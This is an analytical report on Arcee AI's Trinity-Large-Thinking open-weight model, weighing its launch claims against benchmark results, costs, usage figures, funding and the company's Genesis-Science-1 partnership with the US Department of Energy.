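The boldest claim was the tagline of *Trinity-Large-Thinking by Arcee* on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products: "The first open model as performant as Opus 4.6, 96% cheaper". The tagline is unsigned, so it may not be Arcee's wording, but Arcee's results contradict it. Opus 4.6 was ahead on seven of the nine tests in the model card, in some cases by more than ten points. Atkins had claimed only that Thinking came second to Opus on PinchBench, a test of everyday tasks given to agents.

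Mark McQuade, Arcee's chief executive, had made a broader claim than Atkins in the January interview with VentureBeat. He said that Arcee wanted to be "that champion in the US" for open models and that no such champion existed. But the same article named OpenAI as another American developer of open models trained from scratch, and Ai2 had been publishing fully open models for years. McQuade's claim is easier to defend if "champion" means a company whose main business is large open models.

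#### Can the United States lead without open weights?

Atkins made one political argument in the launch post, that the United States needs open weights of its own, under permissive licences, "to fully claim that we're 'leading' in AI". The argument is that a country's lead is incomplete if foreign companies supply the models that everybody else builds on. Atkins did not deny that American companies had the best closed models, and Arcee itself used one, Opus 4.6, as the standard to reach.

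In support, Atkins said that developers and businesses need models they can "inspect, post-train, host, distill, and own". Distilling a model means training a smaller one on its output. Trinity allows all of this, if inspecting a model means examining its weights and not its data. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 does too, under the same licence. These needs are a reason for somebody to publish open weights, but a Chinese company could meet them just as well.

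The case for American weights in particular requires a different argument. Either Lambert's argument about influence over research or the existence of customers whose rules exclude Chinese models would be enough. Atkins used neither in the launch post, though both Atkins and McQuade had spoken about such customers in January.

#### The concession on coding

Atkins said that, with its money and timetable, Arcee did not expect its model to "become the best open coding model in the world overnight", and that it did not think coding was the only problem worth solving. The company concentrated on agents that run around the clock, such as OpenClaw, which can sort a user's email and schedule meetings. A model for these agents has to stay coherent over many steps and be cheap enough to leave running.

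This was a sensible way to spend a small budget, and it makes the launch post more believable. But it left companies that needed a coding model and could not use a Chinese one with reason to look beyond Trinity, and they were among the customers Arcee most wanted. CAISI's tests in late 2025 had shown American open-weight models well behind Chinese ones at fixing software bugs.

### How the press presented it

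The Decoder was fairly restrained. It described Arcee much as Arcee saw itself, as an American start-up that wanted to change a field dominated by Chinese laboratories. But it attributed the claim about the strongest model to Atkins and kept the qualifier "on many axes". Its headline compared Thinking with Claude Opus only on agent tasks, and the article noted that the model was well behind in general reasoning.

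VentureBeat was more enthusiastic. Its headline, which Arcee AI displays on its website, called Thinking a "rare, powerful U.S.-made AI model" that businesses could download and adapt. The article described Arcee as a possible "domestic champion" and Trinity as "sovereign" infrastructure, a word that Atkins did not use in the launch post. "Sovereign" usually means that a country or company can run its AI without depending on a foreign supplier, which downloading a Chinese model also largely makes possible.

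VentureBeat also wrote that Thinking "effectively bridges" the gap that Preview's early users had complained about. It cited Arcee's description of the model and Arcee's scores, but no new reports from those users. The Hacker News commenter who had given Preview 17 out of 25 gave Thinking 16.

The most prominent endorsement in VentureBeat's article came from Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, who said Arcee had shown that American start-ups could lead in open-source AI. Delangue knows the field well but is not neutral, because Hugging Face depends on companies publishing their models and McQuade used to work there. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Hugging Face and Arcee agreed a multi-million-dollar partnership later in 2026 that made Hugging Face the exclusive home for Arcee's models.

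## What the tests showed in April 2026

Arcee backed its launch claims with results on nine benchmarks in the model card, though Atkins relied mainly on one, PinchBench. Independent testers soon published much less favourable results.

### What the benchmarks ask

PinchBench measures how well a model runs the agent program OpenClaw. Kilo Code, a company that offers its customers more than 500 models, created the test to help them choose one. Its *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* describes the 23 tasks in the test at the time of Arcee's release. In the easiest, the agent has to respond to a greeting. In others, it has to turn a request into a calendar file, decline a meeting politely by email, sort an inbox by urgency or explain a technical PDF in very simple language. A script grades some tasks by checking that the right file exists and has the right contents, Claude Opus grades others against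 a written rubric, and some tasks combine both methods. The score is the average over the tasks.

In Tau2, the model acts as a customer-service agent and a second language model plays the customer. In the airline version, the agent changes and refunds bookings under the company's rules. In the telecom version, it helps the customer repair a phone connection, and the customer has to do some of the steps. The agent passes if the bookings or the phone end up in the right state. BFCLv4, a related test from Berkeley, checks whether a model calls the right tool with the right details.

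SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real, human-checked problems from open-source Python projects such as Django and scikit-learn, according to Digital Applied (2026). The model edits the project's code, and the score is the share of problems for which the edited code passes the tests. Arcee ran all five models in the same simple agent program. The official SWE-bench leaderboard also gives every model the same instructions, which Willison considers important for a fair comparison. However, this method doesn't measure what a model could do in a program designed for it.

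The other four are question-and-answer tests:

- IFBench gives precise instructions, such as how often to use a certain word, and a program checks whether the model obeyed. The instructions are of kinds that models are unlikely to have practised.
- AIME25 has 30 competition problems in mathematics, each with a whole number as its answer.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by specialists and hard to answer with a web search.
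- MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with up to ten options each.

These are Arcee's figures, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Trinity-Large-Thinking | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | 91.9 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 | 93.3 |
| Tau2-Airline | 88.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Tau2-Telecom | 94.7 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.9 | 92.1 |
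| BFCLv4 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 77.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 75.6 |
| IFBench | 52.3 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 53.1 |
| AIME25 | 96.3 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.3 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.4 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 89.1 |

### Trinity and the Chinese models on Arcee's figures

Trinity beat all three Chinese models on PinchBench and Tau2-Airline and tied with Kimi K2.5 on AIME25. At least one Chinese model beat it on each of the other six tests, and all three beat it on IFBench, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Trinity lost to GLM-5 on six of the nine tests and to Kimi K2.5 on five, but it beat MiniMax-M2.7 on five.

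Trinity's wins came on small tests. Tau2-Airline has only 50 tasks, so an eight-point lead over Kimi and MiniMax amounts to four tasks. The three-point gap between Trinity and GLM-5 on AIME25 amounts to about one problem. The AIME25 questions have also been on the internet since February 2025, so a model trained later may have seen them with their solutions.

Trinity's losses are harder to attribute to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax fixed about 61 more of the 500 bugs than Trinity did. On GPQA Diamond, Kimi answered about 21 more of the 198 questions correctly. The coding gap is consistent with Atkins's admission that Arcee had not tried to build the best coding model, but the science gap is nearly as wide in percentage terms, and Arcee did not mention it in the launch post.

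Trinity scored 52.3% on IFBench, almost level with Opus, but the Chinese models scored at least 17 points more than Opus. VentureBeat pointed out how close Trinity was to Opus and concluded that Arcee had fixed the Preview model's trouble with following instructions. Coming close to Opus was no great achievement on this test, though, and a company that wants an agent to follow detailed rules would have had reason to worry about Trinity's score.

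### How much weight PinchBench can bear

PinchBench has 23 tasks, each contributing 4.3 points to the score. Trinity was 1.4 points behind Opus and 2.1 ahead of MiniMax, so both gaps are worth half a task or less.

The scores also vary a lot from one run to the next. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, lists each model's best and average scores from the PinchBench leaderboard on 25 March. GLM-5 had a best score of 86.4 and an average of 80.3. Arcee's table gives GLM-5 86.4, so Arcee seems to have compared best runs. Trinity-Large-Thinking's 5.5-point lead over GLM-5 is smaller than the 6.1-point gap between GLM-5's best and average scores.

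Another drawback of best scores is that they can only rise as people submit more runs. On 25 March, Opus 4.6 had a best score of 87.4. A week later, Arcee's table listed it at 93.3, though Anthropic had not released a new version in between. MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 87.1 to 89.8. The averages on 25 March were far closer together, with GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 all between 80.3 and 82.3. Because the leading models' averages on PinchBench differed so little, second place meant little.

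Kilo Code soon replaced this version of the test. Its *PinchBench 2.0 is here* lists several faults. The leaderboard averaged only the tasks a model had completed, so a model that ran one easy task and scored 100% would outrank a model that ran all 23 and scored 94.8%. Grading sometimes started before the record of the agent's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without any warning. At least one task was practically impossible. Nothing suggests that Arcee took advantage of the first fault or that the second helped Trinity in particular, but such faults make small differences in score even less reliable.

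Claude Opus graded part of the work, and a Claude Opus model came first. Language models tend to give higher grades to writing that resembles their own, so Opus may have had a small advantage over the other models, including Trinity. The second version grades with a smaller Claude model, Haiku, by default.

A bigger problem for Arcee's claim is that most PinchBench tasks were easy. *WildClawBench* (2026) also runs models inside OpenClaw, but its tasks are longer, such as finding all the papers from a conference that meet certain conditions. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 89.8% on PinchBench but averaged only 36% on WildClawBench's ten productivity tasks, attempting each once. It failed completely at scheduling a set of calendar events. Scores around 90% on PinchBench therefore show that a model can handle simple office jobs, but they are weak evidence of how well it would perform as a long-running agent,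 the use for which Arcee designed Trinity.

The second version of Kilo's test has 148 tasks, so later scores cannot be compared with April's. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives average scores from the 2 July leaderboard. Kuaishou's new model led with 94.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 93.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 with 87.0. Kuaishou chose which models to show and left Trinity out. Still, the result suggests that three months after Arcee's release, a Chinese company had reached the top of the test Arcee had based its case on.

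### Independent results

Artificial Analysis gave Trinity-Large-Thinking 31.9 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score, where GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7 both had 50. Design for Online's *Arcee AI* (2026) reproduces the results for the separate tests. Arcee had evidently reported its own results honestly, since Artificial Analysis got similar scores on the tests both had run. Artificial Analysis measured 75.2% on GPQA Diamond, where Arcee had reported 76.3%. It measured 56.3% on IFBench, four points more than Arcee, and 90.1% on Tau2, four or five points less than Arcee's telecom score.

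The low total comes largely from tests that Arcee had left out. Trinity scored 22.7% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests agents on difficult command-line tasks, and 14.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Despite near-perfect scores for finding items hidden in long texts, it scored only 33% on a test of reasoning over long documents. This is a significant weakness for an agent that has to work with a long history of earlier steps.

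Trinity did better on the part of the index that covers agents, scoring 56.4, one point above Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and ten above OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium effort. This is the best independent evidence for Arcee's choice to concentrate on agents, but the lead over Qwen is less impressive because that model is about a fifteenth of Trinity's size.

Vals AI, another testing company, added Trinity to its combined index on 4 April. The model scored 18%, with a margin of error of four points, and ranks 61st out of 67. Some of the other models may be newer, so its rank could have been higher at first. Vals AI ran Trinity at a temperature of 0.3, which makes word choice less random than the 0.45 to 0.6 the model card now recommends. That could have lowered Trinity's score a little, but hardly enough to change its rank much.

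The table compares Trinity's index score with those of other open-weight models available in April 2026. The figures come from Artificial Analysis, either directly or through a list by the consultancy MEO Advisors.

| Model | Developer's country | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | China | 744 billion | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 1 trillion | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | China | 397 billion | 45 |
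| Qwen3.5-27B | China | 27 billion | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 31 billion | 39 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | United States | 120 billion | 36 |
| GPT-OSS (larger model) | United States | about 120 billion | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | China | 9 billion | 32 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | United States | 398 billion | 32 |

Trinity was 13 points behind Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, its closest counterpart. Even the Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 32.4 to Trinity's 31.9.

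Trinity beat MiniMax-M2.7 more often than it lost on Arcee's nine tests, but it was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which uses ten. The result depends on which tests are chosen, and a buyer with one job in mind will learn more from the tests closest to that job. The index is the better guide to general ability, because Artificial Analysis chose its tests before Trinity existed and applies them to every model.

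Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI* now gives Trinity a much lower score of 11. The score fell because Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder set of tests, not because the model became worse.

### American and European models

Arcee's table lacks the comparison needed to support Atkins's claim that Arcee has the strongest open model outside China. VentureBeat attempted that comparison but made serious errors. Its PinchBench row lists an IFBench score for GPT-OSS and lists Gemma 4 at 93.3%, the score Arcee reported for Opus.

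Three American open-weight models scored higher than Trinity on the index, and two of them were older. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, released in August 2025, scored 33.3. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, from March 2026, scored 36.0 with 12 billion active parameters, about as many as Trinity uses. So the claim was already wrong on this measure when Atkins made it, though GPT-OSS's lead is too small to matter much.

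Google's Gemma 4 31B, released the same week as Trinity, scored 39.2. Atkins could hardly have tested it in time, but customers could choose it within days. It also beat Trinity on most of the individual tests that both models have results for. There's AI For That's *AI model leaderboard* lists Gemma 4 at 84.3% on GPQA Diamond and 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with Trinity's 76.3% and 83.4%. Gemma 4 scored 36% on Terminal-Bench Hard, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Nemotron 3 Super scored 29%, so both were clearly better than Trinity at this kind of work.

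Gemma 4 31B also runs on a single NVIDIA H100 chip, while the standard setup for Trinity uses eight larger ones. With reasoning switched off, Gemma scored 32, the same as Trinity with reasoning on, and completed the index with 7.1 million output tokens, compared with about 150 million for Trinity. Gemma was the obvious first model to try for a company whose rules excluded Chinese models.

Trinity may have had an advantage in factual knowledge, since a model with 400 billion parameters has more room for facts. Gemma 4 31B scored −45, far below GPT-5's −10, on a factual reliability test by Artificial Analysis, which attributes such results to small model size. But scores on MMLU-Pro, which depends partly on knowledge, show no sign of this advantage.

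Arcee's model card includes one very high coding score, 98.2% on a collection of programming-contest problems called LiveCodeBench, compared with 80.0% for Gemma 4. Arcee did not say which edition of the test it used, and the problems change between editions. It also left LiveCodeBench out of its comparison with the Chinese models. Contest problems are short and self-contained, which may be why Trinity did so well on them but so poorly at fixing bugs in large projects.

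The list from MEO Advisors gives the French company Mistral's Medium 3.5 model 39.2, level with Gemma 4. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super as the two highest-scoring open-weight models from outside China. The top ten were all Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro led with 54, so the best Chinese score had risen four points in the month after Arcee's release.

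### Is Trinity 96% cheaper?

Arcee charged $0.90 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 4.6. Arcee's price was 96.4% lower, so the claim is correct per token. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model writes and how often it succeeds.

Devtake's *Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking is a 399B open MoE* cites Artificial Analysis's count of 150 million output tokens for Trinity on the whole index, compared with a median of 43 million for the models in Artificial Analysis's comparison. Opus 4.6 used 160 million at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At the prices above, Trinity's output cost $135 and Opus's cost $4,000, so Trinity was still about 97% cheaper than Opus at this setting, despite its long reasoning.

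Success rates make a bigger difference. Suppose a company gives each model 100 bugs like those in SWE-bench Verified, and each attempt takes 20,000 output tokens:

| | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output cost of 100 attempts | $1.80 | $50.00 |
| Bugs fixed, at Arcee's measured rates | 63.2 | 75.6 |
| Output cost per bug fixed | $0.03 | $0.66 |

Trinity is still about 96% cheaper per bug fixed, and it would have to use 23 times as many tokens as Opus to cost as much per bug. But it leaves about 12 more bugs for a programmer to fix. Using Trinity saves the company $48.20, so Opus is cheaper overall if each of those bugs takes more than about $4 of the programmer's time. Agents also read many input tokens, and counting them would raise that threshold, though probably not to what a programmer charges to fix a bug.

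For simple tasks, though, Arcee's price argument is sound. Trinity and Opus had nearly the same success rate on PinchBench, so a company that wants an agent to sort email all day, which is the kind of use Arcee had in mind, would keep almost the whole saving from choosing Trinity.

On hard questions, failures can make a cheap model several times as expensive as it looks. In June, MEO Advisors tested Trinity on 151 questions in logic, arithmetic and similar subjects. The test cost $0.91, or 0.6 cents per question. Trinity got 26 right, so each correct answer cost 3.5 cents. It came last of the 22 models in the test.

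Trinity's price was good but not exceptional compared with the Chinese models. GLM-5 used 110 million output tokens on the index, which cost $352 at Zhipu AI's price of $3.20 per million. Trinity cost $135, or 62% less, but scored 18 points lower. MiniMax-M2.7 cost less than a third as much to run as GLM-5, so on this rough comparison it was about as cheap as Trinity and much more capable, though its weights were not free for commercial use.

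Costs also vary by task, which price lists don't show. In *WildClawBench*, running M2.7 cost 3 cents on the calendar task that it failed and $1.11 on a search for conference papers, where it made 137 tool calls and scored 44%. The prices of Chinese models have also diverged since then. LLMBase, a European hosting service, charges $0.60 per million output tokens for Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 Flash and $18 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

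Trinity's speed was a more distinctive advantage. Design for Online recorded about 131 tokens a second in May, while large models from DeepSeek and Moonshot usually ran at 50 to 100, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026). This supports Arcee's argument for a very sparse design, although a model that writes more tokens than its competitors must generate them faster to finish at the same time.

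### Which claims hold up

Trinity-Large-Thinking was not the strongest open model from outside China in general ability. Two American models had higher index scores before its release, and a third joined them that week. Atkins claimed it was the strongest "on many axes", which is harder to refute but still an exaggeration, because the results support the claim on only a few. At launch, Trinity's best PinchBench run beat those of all other open models. It may also have led on LiveCodeBench, and its independent score for agents was respectable.

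None of these tests measured the base model. Arcee's main business was adapting models for customers, some of whom might have preferred a 400-billion-parameter base to a small model that already scored better on tests. The claim could be truer of Trinity as a base for adaptation, but Arcee did not make that argument in April.

Trinity rivalled the Chinese models on simple office tasks and customer service. By Arcee's own measurements, it was clearly behind them at fixing software, answering science questions and following precise instructions. The Product Hunt slogan of Opus-level performance was true only for tasks easy enough for both models.

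Even the most generous version of the American claim held only until 4 June, when NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with about 550 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) reported a score of 47.7, nearly 16 points higher than Trinity's.

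## Reception, use and money after the release

Much of the early praise for Trinity-Large-Thinking concerned its origin, licence and price. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking* described developers' response as largely positive and attributed it to a desire for more open weights from American companies. Researchers on X called the model "insanely cheap" for its size. Neither view depended on how well the model handled hard tasks. The model did less well in two small outside tests. The Hacker News commenter who gave it 25 database tasks found it no better than Preview, and in June it came last of 22 models on MEO Advisors' questions.

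### Supporters with a stake in Arcee

Several of the model's prominent supporters had business ties to Arcee. Clément Delangue, who said Arcee had shown that start-ups could lead in open-source AI, runs the site that hosts its models. Johannes Hagemann, the chief technology officer of Prime Intellect, said the Trinity models show "what a focused, highly technical U.S. lab can accomplish". Prime Intellect had managed the chips for the training run. NVIDIA, which made the chips, published Hagemann's remark in a customer story that also credits Arcee with training a model that large "without training loss spikes". This is accurate for the final run, but the story leaves out the first attempts, in which the experts collapsed.

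*Paying Twice for Intelligence*, from early investor Flybridge, calls Thinking one of the most capable open-weight reasoning models from any Western laboratory. That description is generous, because GPT-OSS, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 were all ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's index within days of its release.

A more measured essay carried by PodRocket lists Arcee with NVIDIA and Google among the developers through which American open models were "slowly gaining steam". It also argues that the Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and have no immediate way to train on the scale of the largest American companies. If so, American developers have a better chance of catching up than the early 2026 rankings suggested, though most American computing power belongs to companies far richer than Arcee.

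Nathan Lambert interviewed Arcee's leaders in January 2026 as a sympathetic outsider. In June he became Arcee's research adviser, so any later judgement he makes about Arcee or its competitors comes from an interested party. This matters less for the download counts that Interconnects publishes, because anyone can check them on Hugging Face.

### How much people used the two versions

Arcee's best evidence of demand came from Preview, which processed 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first two months, according to NVIDIA, or about 56 billion a day. On 1 March, one of its busiest days, it processed 80.6 billion. NVIDIA and VentureBeat both call it the most-used open model "in the U.S.", which could mean the most popular open model made in America or the one Americans used most. It also ranked fourth worldwide in the OpenClaw collection, a list of models that people use with that agent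 program.

This was a remarkable result for a company of 30 people, but still well short of the leading Chinese models. MiniMax-M2.5 processed 4.55 trillion tokens in about two weeks of February. Preview was also free. A user who leaves OpenClaw running around the clock can go through millions of tokens a day, so a free model is attractive even if a better one is cheap.

Thinking had far less traffic, as these figures show:

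| Version | Where and when | Tokens | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview (free) | OpenRouter, first two months | 3.37 trillion | about 56 billion |
| Thinking | Kilo Code, first three weeks | 55.2 billion | at least 2.6 billion |
| Thinking | OpenClaw, first three weeks | 25.6 billion | at least 1.2 billion |
| Thinking (paid) | OpenRouter, one week in May 2026 | 3.1 to 3.8 billion | about 0.5 billion |

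The figures for Kilo Code and OpenClaw come from NVIDIA. They total about 81 billion tokens in nearly three weeks, roughly what Preview processed on 1 March alone. OpenRouter's page for Thinking showed weekly totals of 3.11 billion and 3.8 billion tokens at different times in May, about a hundredth of Preview's weekly average.

The drop is better evidence about price than about quality. Preview remained free until 30 May, so people who liked Arcee's models could keep using one without paying. Thinking also had a free version that month, according to Design for Online's *Trinity Large Thinking (free)* (2026), and the paid figures probably exclude its traffic. They also exclude customers who bought directly from Arcee. Even so, few OpenRouter users were willing to pay for Thinking, although it cost a small fraction of what Anthropic charged for Opus.

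Downloads were low too. In September 2026, Arcee's model card showed 3,978 downloads over the previous month. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, released on 4 September, had 410,100 within days, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. GLM-5.3 had an advantage in this comparison, because people rush to download a new model and Trinity was five months old. Very large models from lesser-known developers also tend to start slowly. K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model from a laboratory called IFM, came out on the same day as GLM-5.3 and had 1,200 downloads when GLM-5.3 had 410,100.

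Download counts also miss much private use. Arcee built the model for companies that would run it themselves, but nothing public shows how many did.

### Charging for a model that anyone may host

Even if Preview's users had paid, Arcee would not have made much money from them. At $0.90 per million tokens, Arcee's price for Thinking's output, all 3.37 trillion tokens would have brought in about $3 million.

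The real figure would have been much lower, because agents use far more input tokens than output tokens, and input tokens are cheaper. In one day's traffic on OpenRouter, Thinking processed 85.4 million input tokens and generated about 2 million output tokens, so input made up nearly 98% of the total. OpenRouter's listed price per million tokens was $0.22 for input and $0.85 for output. With that mix, the average price is about $0.23 per million tokens, and Preview would have earned roughly $800,000 in its two months.

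Arcee had spent $20 million on its models. At $0.23 per million tokens, it would have to sell about 85 trillion tokens to recover that, which would take more than four years at Preview's pace. This estimate excludes the cost of the chips that run the model. Thinking's paid traffic on OpenRouter in May was worth less than $900 a week.

Arcee may not even receive all of that. Both of Trinity's licences let any company host the model and charge for it without paying Arcee, and OpenRouter can pass a customer's request to any of the hosts it works with. *Trinity Large Thinking*, a guide from the American cloud company Vultr, explains how to run the model on rented machines, and customers who follow it pay Vultr. Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face lists the model for one of its servers. NVIDIA wrote that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services would offer the model soon.

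These hosts make Trinity easier to buy, especially for a company that already has a contract with Amazon or Microsoft. But they limit what Arcee can charge. A host has no training costs to recover, so it can make a profit at any price above the cost of computing. If Arcee charges much more than that, customers can get the same model elsewhere for less. Anthropic doesn't have this problem with Claude Opus, because nobody can offer that model without Anthropic's agreement.

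Arcee therefore has to sell something besides access to the model. In January 2026 it planned to charge for tools that let customers adapt its models on hardware Arcee provides, according to TBPN Digest's *Arcee AI launches 400B-parameter sovereign US language model* (2026). Tools can serve many customers at once, while Arcee's old consulting work took up its researchers' time. But Arcee had already given up charging for one tool, MergeKit, because customers could rebuild it. Renting out hardware is harder to copy, but it puts Arcee in competition with cloud companies.

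Flybridge bases its case for the business on an argument from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that companies using closed AI give the supplier both money and the knowledge they reveal to make the model useful. The supplier can learn about a customer's work from every prompt, correction and test result. A company that runs open weights on its own machines keeps that knowledge to itself and can use it to train the model further. Flybridge expects that as models become similar in quality, businesses will choose between them on cost, control and trust.

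This is a good argument for using open weights, but a weaker one for paying Arcee for them. A company that downloads Qwen under the Apache licence gets the same control, and a company with the staff to run and retrain a model may not need Arcee. Arcee's likely customers are companies that want an American model but lack the skills to adapt it themselves. In August, Arcee added DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models to its paid service, which let it also earn money from companies that preferred Chinese models, although many other providers host those models too.

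### Why the leading venture firms refused

Investors saw the same difficulty. "Every tier-one VC pretty much said no," McQuade told The Wall Street Journal in an article of 2 August 2026, which PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026) summarises. *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a longer summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the investors' reasons. Many doubted that a company could earn real revenue from models it gives away. Others worried that successful open models would damage OpenAI and Anthropic.

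Joe Floyd, a partner at Emergence Capital, had invested early in Arcee and helped it look for money. Investors repeatedly told him that they did not want open models to succeed because they already owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Floyd had an interest in blaming other investors' conflicts of interest rather than Arcee's prospects, but many firms did have such conflicts. AI start-ups raised $255.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly two thirds of it in three deals, for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to the Journal, the closed labs had relationships with almost every top investor in Silicon Valley.

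The two reasons are compatible, because a free model can force down its competitors' prices without making money for its developer. The Journal reported that OpenAI and other American companies had recently cut the prices of some of their best models to compete with Chinese ones.

American open-weight companies could still raise large sums. Reflection AI had raised more than $2 billion before releasing an open model, with NVIDIA as a major investor. NVIDIA has a reason to invest that most venture firms lack, because companies that train or run open models buy its chips. Arcee, which had released a 400-billion-parameter model, had raised $50 million in total, at a valuation of $240 million. Trinity's test scores may not have helped it raise more. As the Journal pointed out, the model trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's on many common benchmarks.

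McQuade thought venture funds' public statements did not match their behaviour. More and more people on X were calling for American open models, and McQuade had probably spoken to every venture fund among them. The company still expected to close a new funding round soon and planned to spend the money on larger, more capable models.

### Genesis-Science-1

On 22 July 2026, Arcee announced that it would develop Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research, with the US Department of Energy. The department runs 17 national laboratories and leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump started by executive order in November 2025. The mission is meant to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

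The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) calls Arcee the first industry partner in its programme for open-weight models, but another open-weight company had already joined the wider mission. Two months earlier, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that Reflection would provide models to the national laboratories. The department is also inviting other companies to contribute open-weight models.

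#### What the model is supposed to do

Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model in the trillion-parameter class, built on the next generation of Trinity. It would be at least twice as large as Trinity Large. The model is meant to carry out long research tasks as an agent. For example, a scientist might inherit an old Fortran program, a simulation that stopped halfway and inconsistent logs. The agent would have to repair the code, decide which results to trust, restart the simulation and write a report.

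Arcee plans to train the model for this work in what it calls workbenches, each of which reproduces a real research project, including its code, data, tools and failures. The first areas include experimental analysis, materials science, energy systems and modernising supercomputer code. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) also describes a control system around the model that runs approved tools in isolated environments and records every prompt, tool call and change to the code. People must approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of computing resources, and the model will not have general access to the department's systems.

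The next Trinity will need stronger command-line skills and better reasoning over long documents for the project's work with old code and long logs. Trinity-Large-Thinking did poorly at both in Artificial Analysis's tests. A larger model trained on real research projects could well do better. Scientists at the laboratories will judge its results, which would be a more useful test than another PinchBench score.

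Arcee's reasons for open weights are more convincing for national laboratories than in its general marketing. A laboratory may have to keep one version of a model for years so that researchers can repeat an analysis. It may also have to run the model without an outside connection and adapt it to a narrow field. A closed service is poorly suited to these needs. A Chinese open-weight model would meet them, but American origin is also a reasonable requirement for a laboratory that handles sensitive work.

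Arcee praised its Chinese competitors while making this case, saying that DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax and GLM had "built excellent models that people rely on". Arcee would gain customers from a ban on foreign models, but it considered better American models a more durable answer than restrictions, which it thought could help at the margins.

#### Who pays, and when it could be ready

The announcements mention no payment to Arcee. In the division of work they describe, Arcee obtains the computing power, prepares the data, trains the model and builds the system around it, while the department's scientists supply research material, define the tasks and check the results. The partnership is therefore an expense for Arcee at first. In return, the company gets scientific data and expert criticism that few companies could buy, and a government partner whose name should reassure cautious customers.

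Arcee may not be able to use all of that material in its commercial models. Universities, laboratories and companies can offer data through a portal run by Argonne National Laboratory, but they keep ownership and set the terms of use. The department reviews each offer for its scientific value and the rights attached to it. This process could give Genesis-Science-1 better-documented scientific data than Trinity Large had. Arcee has promised to publish the weights, a technical report and some of the workbenches, but not the full training data, so the model will probably be open-weight and not open source.

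Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, said in a statement on the U.S. Department of Energy's page *About Genesis-Science-1* that the model is "answerable to the scientists who do it", where "it" is the work of the national laboratories. On the same page, McQuade repeated the argument of the April launch more briefly: "A country cannot lead in AI if everything it leads in is closed".

Arcee promised to release the model by the end of 2026. It first set a deadline of 6 August for applications to supply data, but the U.S. Department of Energy's portal later gave 14 August. The department published its own notice of the programme only on 7 August, a day after the first deadline. The first contributors had until 28 August to deliver material for the main training and until 14 September for post-training.

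Trinity Large's main training run took 33 days, and Arcee spent about two more months on post-training before it released Thinking. If Arcee started the main run of Genesis-Science-1 as soon as the first data arrived and worked at the same pace, it would finish at the end of November. A larger model needs more computation for the same amount of text unless it is even sparser, so Arcee would need a bigger cluster to keep that pace. It could save time by training the next Trinity first and adding the scientific material later. The department expects further rounds of contributions every three months, which suggests work on the Genesis models will continue well after the first release.

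### The September funding round and Arcee's next target

Arcee announced its new funding on 16 September 2026. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reported that Vista Equity Partners, Cambium Capital and Emergence Capital led the round. Arcee did not disclose the amount, but a source told Fortune that it was at least $150 million. Fortune put the company's value at $1 billion before the new money, more than four times its earlier valuation of $240 million.

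Little of this contradicts McQuade's complaint about the leading venture firms. Emergence had backed Arcee since at least 2024. Microsoft's M12 and a firm listed as P7, apparently the Prosperity7 fund that led the 2025 round, had also invested before. Vista is a private equity firm that specialises in business software. Hitachi and Wipro, which also invested, sell technology services to large companies and could bring Arcee customers.

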